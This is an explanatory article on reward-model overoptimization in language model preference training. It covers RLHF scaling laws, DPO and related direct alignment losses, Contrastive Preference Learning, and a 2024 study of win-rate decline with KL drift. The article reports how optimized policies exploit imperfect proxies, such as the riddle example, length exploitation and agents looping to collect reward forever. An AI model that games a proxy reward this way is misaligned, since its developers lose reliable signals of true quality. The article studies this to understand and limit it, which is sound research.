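# SCALAR Lab's work on language model alignment: overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms

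## Background: reward models, overoptimization and direct alignment

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer requests in ways people like. Much of this later training relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A finite set of these choices is only a stand-in for what people want. Overoptimization means continuing to optimize a stand-in while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers first measured it in systems where a separate model scores each response. Newer methods have no such scoring model, so it is much less obvious what overoptimization means for them.

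Scott Niekum directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR) at UMass Amherst and came to language models from robotics. According to UMass Amherst's profile *Scott Niekum*, he earned his doctorate there in 2013 under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and was on the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin from 2015 to 2022. His earlier research covered imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from human demonstrations, and algorithms with probabilistic safety guarantees. In the 2019 talk *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, he called safe imitation learning the harder case because the robot does not know the demonstrator's reward function, or what the person was trying to achieve. Inferring what people want from limited evidence is also the central difficulty in training language models on preferences. On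 the Future of Life Institute's page *Scott Niekum*, he says he works on alignment at the design stage because by the time many harms appear, it will be too late to change the basic technology or the habits of the people who build it.

The lab contributed to two papers on preference training, both with first authors from Stanford. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, led by Joey Hejna, presents a method for learning from comparisons of behaviour without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. Its five equal contributors include Rafael Rafailov, who is listed first, and Yaswanth Chittepu of UMass Amherst. Niekum is the last author.

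### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy here is a model that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Next, developers sample pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the answers. Fitting requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

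$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is preferred about 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

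Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the policy to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

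The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has drifted from the reference policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and at one nat the trained policy's own responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. A small β means a large KL budget, so the policy can move further from the reference policy to increase reward.

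### The rise and fall of true reward

Drift is risky because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited range of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can drift before the estimate becomes misleading. Tracking true quality through many training runs would have taken an impractical number of human judgements, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

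They did this with PPO and with best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One test riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was a sponge. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At 30,000 samples, the top response was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model, itself not a human judge, rated above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

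For reinforcement learning, a two-parameter formula fitted the gold score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's reward to zero. Then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but β is already taken here). The derivative is $a - b - b\log d$, so true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. It is back at its starting value when $\log d = a/b$, which is at $e$ times $d^*$. Since KL is the square of $d$, that is about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. If true reward peaks at 20 nats, the formula predicts that by about 148 nats the policy will be no better than before training.

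The curve always has the same shape. With $s = d/d^*$, the gain is $s(1 - \log s)$ times its peak value. The peak is broad, so a run that stops at half the peak's KL keeps 95% of the peak gain, and one that reaches double the KL keeps 92%. If the formula holds, only a large overshoot would erase the gain.

The reinforcement learning formula is an empirical fit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails near the origin because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Their strongest test was of the best-of-*n* formula, $d(a - bd)$. They chose that form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way. Their setting also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

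Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and roughly the same $a$, which moves the gold score's peak to a higher KL. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and extra passes over the same comparisons had no effect on the gold score. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

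They attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. Suppose longer answers are always better in the comparison data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, at which point extra length stops helping. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce the hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant, which has the wrong values but ranks every response correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors line up with the responses that optimization favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of selecting among sampled responses, true reward either moves in one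 direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The proxy is learned from a finite number of comparisons, so the curve's height and turning point must both depend on that number. This dependence is still under study, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how to set the KL budget to account for it.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because it requires several large models and sampling from the policy throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can pursue the same objective with an ordinary classification loss on the comparison data. They derived their method, DPO, by solving the RLHF objective analytically.

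Fix a prompt and a reward function, and define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the RLHF objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

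To illustrate the effect of β, suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and one scores 0.2 higher. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 55% when β = 1 and 88% when β = 0.1.

For a real language model the formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore took logarithms and solved for the reward:

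$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. It cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, it is $\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Putting this in the place of the reward gives a loss that needs nothing but the comparisons, with $y_w$ the response that the person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected and $u$ the margin between their implicit rewards:

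$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy itself as the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs where the implicit reward currently gives the rejected response a higher score.

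On a summarization task judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The method spread quickly. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models among the models trained with it. He thinks DPO's largest effect was to make preference training cheap enough for many more people to experiment with.

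### The general loss

DPO is one member of a family. In the 2024 study Rafailov and colleagues call its members direct alignment algorithms (DAAs) and write their common loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[g(u)\big]$$

Here $u$ is still the margin by which the implicit reward favours the chosen response, and $g$ is a convex function. The study compares three choices of $g$.

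| Method | $g(u)$ | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $-\log \sigma(u)$ | always rewards a larger margin, though less and less |
| IPO (squared) | $(u-1)^2$ | pulls the margin towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,\, 1-u)$ | has no effect once the margin reaches 1 |

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already described this correspondence with textbook classification losses. They also proved that the link to RLHF still holds when $g$ changes: the policy that minimizes the loss is the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward function that minimizes the matching reward-model loss.

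Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to address a problem with DPO. When people always choose the same response in a pair, the Bradley-Terry model can only express that certainty as an infinite gap in reward, and the optimal policy for an infinite gap gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples often appear to be. If 80% of people would choose one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's choice is always unanimous. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because in practice it underfits and its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks that accidental protection. IPO uses a squared loss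 that gives the margin a finite target.

The 2024 study calls its hinge version "SLiC", but it differs from the original method. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge to the policy's raw log-probabilities, without normalizing by the reference policy, and added a supervised term to keep the model close to its fine-tuned state. The 2024 study drops the supervised term and applies the hinge to the ratios in $u$.

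In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, optimization kept producing new responses, some unlike anything in the proxy reward model's training data, and favored those the proxy scored too highly. Direct alignment algorithms, in their basic, offline form, use no separate reward model and sample no responses during training. They fit a fixed set of comparisons, as a supervised classifier would.

Early work on direct alignment hinted at problems. Zhao and colleagues found that when they trained directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. The DPO paper reports a slight drop in win rate late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues ask whether it might be overoptimization. The 2024 study found that DAAs commonly get worse with more optimization. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as "in some sense" puzzling, since DAAs have no separate reward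 model to exploit.

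## 2023: Contrastive Preference Learning and the limits of finite data

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) comes from robotics, where people compare short clips of behaviour. Its loss closely resembles DPO's, but it starts from a theory of what people's comparisons express. The CPL paper contains the first version of the argument that the 2024 study uses to explain overoptimization in direct alignment.

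### Summed reward or regret

In robotics, a policy gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in a state $s$, and a segment is a short run of states and actions. Most methods assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, including Niekum, argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this assumption is flawed.

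Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two segments start five steps from the goal and last two steps each. In one the robot moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both segments score −2, so a model that uses only summed reward predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Most people would presumably prefer the segment in which the robot moves towards the goal.

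Regret captures the difference. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the negative sum of its advantages. The robot that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away loses two points, one for the step and one for the step back, so the other robot has a regret of 4.

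The regret preference model puts summed advantages where the Bradley-Terry model has rewards. For a preferred segment $\tau^+$ and a rejected segment $\tau^-$,

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 1$, the model predicts that people will choose the approaching robot 98% of the time. Regret also differs from partial return when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but regret measures the decision to buy it, which was still poor.

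Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons generated by regret contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, but comparisons generated by partial return sometimes do not. For example, if an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, changing that penalty to a one-point bonus would make avoiding the goal forever the best policy. Partial return would still produce the same comparisons between segments of equal length, because the change raises both totals by the same amount.

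To see which model better fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare segments from a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies, though this evidence comes from one simple task. The regret model assumes that people recognize good behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where people lack expertise. They also suspect that training or interface design can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this possibility, and notes that partial return remains appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler.

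Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, again including Niekum, proposed an explanation for why methods that assume partial return succeed even if people judge by regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), they suggested that these methods learn an estimate of the optimal advantage and then use it as a reward. This mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state then scores zero and the others score less, so always taking the highest-scoring action is optimal, and reinforcement learning only adds computation.

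If an inexact estimate gives some loop of actions a positive total, an agent that mistakes the estimate for a reward can gain forever by never finishing its task. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, the two ways of using the estimate performed differently in 75, and the loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. In language model training a whole response usually counts as a single action, so the same code runs whether one calls the learned score a reward or an advantage.

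### From advantages to a policy

Regret is harder to learn from than summed reward. Computing it for a candidate reward function requires the best policy for that function, and this policy changes at every training step. Earlier implementations had not gone beyond simple grid worlds. Fitting the advantages directly is also awkward, because an arbitrary function of states and actions is not generally the optimal advantage for any reward.

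*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems. Rafailov proposed the link between advantages and probabilities that the method is based on. Harshit Sikchi of UT Austin contributed to the theory and ran experiments, and Niekum was one of four senior authors who advised.

The link comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for doing well:

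$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the value of randomness. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

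An action that the optimal policy takes 10% of the time therefore has an advantage of about −2.3α. This changes the meaning of regret slightly. If the only two available actions are equally good, each has probability one half and an advantage of −0.69α, whereas under the ordinary definition both would have an advantage of zero.

Hejna and colleagues then put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitted the regret model to the comparisons. If $S_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is a segment's score, the loss is

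$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau^+) - S_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\big]$$

Like DPO, CPL trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no reward function, value function or new behaviour from the policy.

Hejna and colleagues proved that minimizing this loss recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model and a sufficiently flexible policy. At the minimum, the predicted preference probability must match the true one for every possible pair of segments, which determines the segments' scores up to a shared constant. Because a policy's action probabilities must sum to one in every state, the proof can remove this constant, one action at a time, until the learned and true advantages agree everywhere.

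Contrastive Preference Learning also proves that the advantages CPL learns are always the optimal advantages for some reward function, however little data it has. This guarantee is weak because any policy, including one that nobody would want, is optimal for the reward $\alpha \log \pi$.

DPO is the case of CPL in which each segment is a single step and both segments start in the same state. For a language model, the segments are two responses to the same prompt. Nothing follows that step, so $A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels because both responses share it. Regret and summed reward then predict the same choices. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty turns $\alpha \log \pi^*$ into $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, DPO's implicit reward, and the CPL loss becomes the DPO loss.

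With longer segments, the same substitution gives a multi-step version of DPO. Hejna and colleagues suggested using CPL on multi-turn conversations, but they knew of no dataset of preferences over them. All their experiments used simulated robots rather than language models.

### Experiments on simulated robots

The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. Hejna and colleagues trained a policy for each task to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes of its behaviour, and cut 64-step segments from them. The comparisons were synthetic, based on estimates of each segment's regret from a separate agent trained until it always succeeded.

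The "dense" datasets included a comparison for every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million in total. The "sparse" datasets had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. The policy observed either the state of the simulation, as a list of numbers, or 64-by-64-pixel images.

The main comparison was with Preference IQL (P-IQL), which fits a reward function to the comparisons and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler baseline, imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table gives Hejna and colleagues' success rates in percent, with CPL first and P-IQL second. The averages in the last row are calculated from those rates.

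| Task | State, dense | Images, dense | State, sparse | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 80.0 / 70.6 | 80.0 / 83.7 | 83.2 / 75.0 | 78.5 / 80.0 |
| Button Press | 24.5 / 16.2 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 29.8 / 19.5 | 31.3 / 27.2 |
| Door Open | 80.0 / 69.0 | 73.6 / 68.0 | 77.9 / 79.0 | 70.2 / 74.8 |
| Drawer Open | 83.6 / 71.1 | 80.3 / 76.0 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 79.5 / 80.3 |
| Plate Slide | 61.1 / 49.6 | 57.3 / 51.2 | 56.4 / 55.5 | 61.0 / 54.8 |
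| Sweep Into | 70.4 / 60.6 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 72.0 / 72.5 |
| Average | 66.6 / 56.2 | 64.5 / 61.5 | 67.9 / 63.1 | 65.4 / 64.9 |

CPL's advantage is clearest with state observations and dense comparisons, where it leads on all six tasks. With images and sparse comparisons, the two methods perform about equally. Supervised fine-tuning averaged between 51% and 54% on every dataset. Hejna and colleagues also ran PPO on the state-based tasks, where it averaged about 60% despite collecting 3.84 million extra steps of experience. PPO beat CPL on Bin Picking with dense comparisons, and on Door Open and Plate Slide with sparse comparisons.

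CPL also trained faster than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours rather than 16.5 for 200,000 steps from images on one graphics card. It had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL, which trains a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

Two features of the set-up limit what these results can show. The labels came from the preference model that CPL assumes, though Hejna and colleagues argue that regret labels should help P-IQL too, since an advantage function makes an easy reward to learn from. Each score is also a method's best average over a window of eight checkpoints, across three or four random seeds. A policy that peaked early and then got worse would keep its peak score, so the table cannot show overoptimization.

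The later version of the paper adds a test on real human preferences, using 100 or 500 comparisons for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. These were too few to train on directly, so Hejna and colleagues first fitted a model that predicts which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs.

CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, where P-IQL scored 88.6 and Preference Transformer, which uses a transformer as its reward model, scored 86.7. On one walking dataset, CPL scored 48.3, while P-IQL scored 71.6 and Preference Transformer scored 76.6. On the other two datasets, CPL finished second to Preference Transformer. Hejna and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that the walking preferences may not follow regret because a single person labelled them using rules planned in advance.

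### What a finite set of comparisons leaves open

The theorem about recovering the optimal policy needs unlimited data. To see what happens without it, write $\log \pi$ as a long list of numbers, one for every pair of a state and an action. Comparison $i$ becomes a list $x_i$ of the same length. It has $\gamma^t$ at each pair that the preferred segment visits at step $t$, $-\gamma^t$ at each pair that the rejected segment visits, and zero everywhere else. The loss is then

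$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\alpha\, x_i^\top \log \pi\big)$$

This is logistic regression with the log-probabilities as coefficients. If the lists $x_i$ are the rows of a matrix $X$, then any change $u$ to the log-probabilities that lies in the null space of $X$, so that $Xu = 0$, leaves every comparison's margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A realistic problem has far more state-action pairs than comparisons, so the null space is large.

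Rafailov and colleagues applied this argument to direct alignment in their 2024 study. Their list has one entry, $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, for each pair of a prompt and a response. Each comparison puts $+1$ at the chosen response and $-1$ at the rejected one. They replace the logistic loss with the convex function $g$, so the argument also covers IPO and SLiC.

Their Proposition 1, adapted from the CPL paper, gives two conditions under which infinitely many minima of the loss put probability on out-of-distribution responses (those unlike the responses in the comparison data). The null space must contain a non-zero change confined to the compared responses, and every prompt must have at least one response missing from the data. The proof starts from a minimum and lowers the probability of some compared responses without changing any margin, so the probabilities sum to less than one.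 The remainder can go to an unseen response, which does not affect the loss because it appears in no comparison.

The second condition is almost always true of language, since no dataset contains every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues say the first is harder to satisfy and that conflicting comparisons are one way to meet it. But the first condition always holds for pairs of responses to the same prompt, because multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Conflicting comparisons are instead needed for DPO's loss to have a minimum, because without them the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

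Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses. In the data $y_1$ beats $y_2$ once, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ once, and $y_3$ never appears. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The reference probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ cancel, and the total DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma(u) - \log \sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

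This is smallest when $u = 0$, so that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely. Every policy of the form $(p,\, p,\, 1-2p)$ with $p$ above 0 and at most 0.5 therefore has the same minimal loss, whatever the value of β. These policies are very different from one another:

| Policy | Probability of the unseen response | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0% | 0.22 nats |
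| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 20% | 0 nats |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 80% | 0.83 nats |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 98% | 1.48 nats |

As $p$ approaches zero, the KL divergence approaches $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. In the third row, the implicit reward is $-1.39\beta$ for each of the compared responses and $+1.39\beta$ for $y_3$, so the response with no data has the highest implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues list (0, 0, 1) among the minima, but it is a minimum only as a limit, because the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$, and therefore the loss, is undefined when both have a probability of exactly zero.

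Ordinary RLHF has no better information about $y_3$ than DPO does, and its reward model could also score $y_3$ too highly. But its second stage includes an explicit KL penalty, which would distinguish these four policies. In DPO's loss, β only multiplies the margin, which is zero here, so changing β doesn't affect the loss.

Training may not reach these bad minima. If training on this example started at the reference policy and used both comparisons in every step, their gradients would cancel and the policy would never change. The result of a real run depends on the network, the optimizer and the order of the data. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a toy tree of choices, and training shifted probability to unseen paths.

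### Breaking the tie

Hejna and colleagues had already run into this problem with robots, for which unfamiliar actions lead to unfamiliar states. Their remedy was a "bias" regularizer adapted from An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, another method that learns a policy from preferences without a reward model. It multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

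$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(S_\theta(\tau^+) - \lambda\, S_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\big]$$

If the policy shifts probability to unseen actions and both segments' scores fall by δ, the changes cancel in the original loss. The new loss multiplies the rejected segment's score by λ, so the margin shrinks by $(1-\lambda)\delta$ and the loss rises. Among policies with the same original loss, the new loss is therefore lower for those that keep more probability on the actions in the data.

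With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, CPL's loss for each comparison in the three-response example is $\log(1 + 1/\sqrt{p})$. This is 0.88 at $p = 0.5$, 0.95 at $p = 0.4$ and 1.43 at $p = 0.1$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The only minimum is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The regularizer therefore pulls the policy towards the compared responses rather than towards the reference policy, and $y_3$ gets zero probability even if it is the best response.

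That caution is often sensible for a robot with a fixed dataset, and this regularizer worked best of those Hejna and colleagues tried. On the Drawer Open task, performance was generally good at every value of λ they tested, though they thought more tuning would have improved it. The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses in the 2024 study have no such regularizer.

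## 2024: measuring overoptimization without a reward model

The null-space argument shows that a direct alignment algorithm can shift probability to responses for which it has no data, but not how much this harms a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues measured the harm in a study they presented at NeurIPS 2024. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they had no proxy score to compare with true quality, so they plotted a model's win rate, meaning how often a judge preferred its responses, against its KL divergence from the reference policy.

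### The training runs

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset contains about 92,000 pairs of summaries, each labeled with the summary a person preferred. The models came from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and had 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. After supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues trained each size of model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data (one epoch), and they also evaluated intermediate checkpoints.

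They kept most of the settings from the original DPO code and used the same learning rate for every method and model size. Some differences between methods and sizes may therefore arise because the settings suit some better than others.

For each evaluation, the policy summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between each summary and one from the dataset. The two appeared in random order because such judges tend to favour one position. With this sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration once and give no error bars, since they used their computing budget to cover more configurations. A gap of 4 or 5 points between two checkpoints therefore means little by itself, and the evidence comes from patterns that recur across many runs.

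### Win rate and drift

All three methods produced a hump. As β fell and the policies drifted further, the win rate rose, peaked and then declined.

The decline also happened within single runs. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The smaller models behaved similarly. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps of 128 pairs each, or about 23,000 pairs, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 steps. The policies declined without seeing any pair twice, whereas overfitting is usually associated with a model memorizing examples it sees repeatedly.

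Noise probably exaggerates the size of these declines. If four checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would still score about 3 points above its true win rate on average, making the others look worse. But if noise were the only cause, the best score would be equally likely at every checkpoint, and in these runs it repeatedly came early.

IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, while DPO and SLiC behaved alike. This is roughly what Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues would have predicted, since they designed IPO's squared loss to keep the KL constraint effective. Rafailov and colleagues add that fixed margins had also made earlier imitation learning methods more stable, including one that Niekum helped develop. But a finite target for the margin can't be the whole explanation, because SLiC's hinge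 loss also stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, and SLiC did no better than DPO. Unlike SLiC, IPO also reduces margins that overshoot the target, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

Comparing methods at the same β is not entirely fair either, because β multiplies the margin inside a different loss function for each method. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, since a policy can drift far in directions unrelated to reward, or change its behaviour a great deal while KL stays small.

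Model size strongly affected overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger models at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Both larger models did significantly better, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy barely moved the peak. However, they also found that a larger reward model did move it, and in direct alignment the same network is both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. That would make the two results compatible, though neither study tested this explanation.

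The GPT-4 judge is itself a proxy. People supplied the training labels, whereas in Gao and colleagues' work the gold model supplied both the labels and the evaluation. A falling win rate could therefore partly reflect a policy that has learned something the human raters liked but GPT-4 rates lower. This is closer to real use, where labels and goals also differ, but it makes the cause of a decline harder to identify.

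Rafailov and colleagues did not train the same models with ordinary RLHF, so their results can't show which approach degrades more. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate comparison of offline methods with online ones, which sample from the policy during training. Both overoptimized, but the offline methods degraded more.

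### Fitting the curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, to their own results, replacing the gold score with the win rate. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. They call this accuracy somewhat surprising, but they also report that a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the square root rather than the logarithm, since the square root lets the fitted win rate climb quickly at low KL and decline more slowly later.

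A quadratic in $d$ with no constant term has the form $d(a - bd)$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-*n* sampling. The data from direct alignment therefore don't distinguish between their two formulas, even though the formulas give different results after the peak. Under the quadratic, the gain over the starting point disappears at 4 times the KL of the peak, compared with 7.4 times under the other formula.

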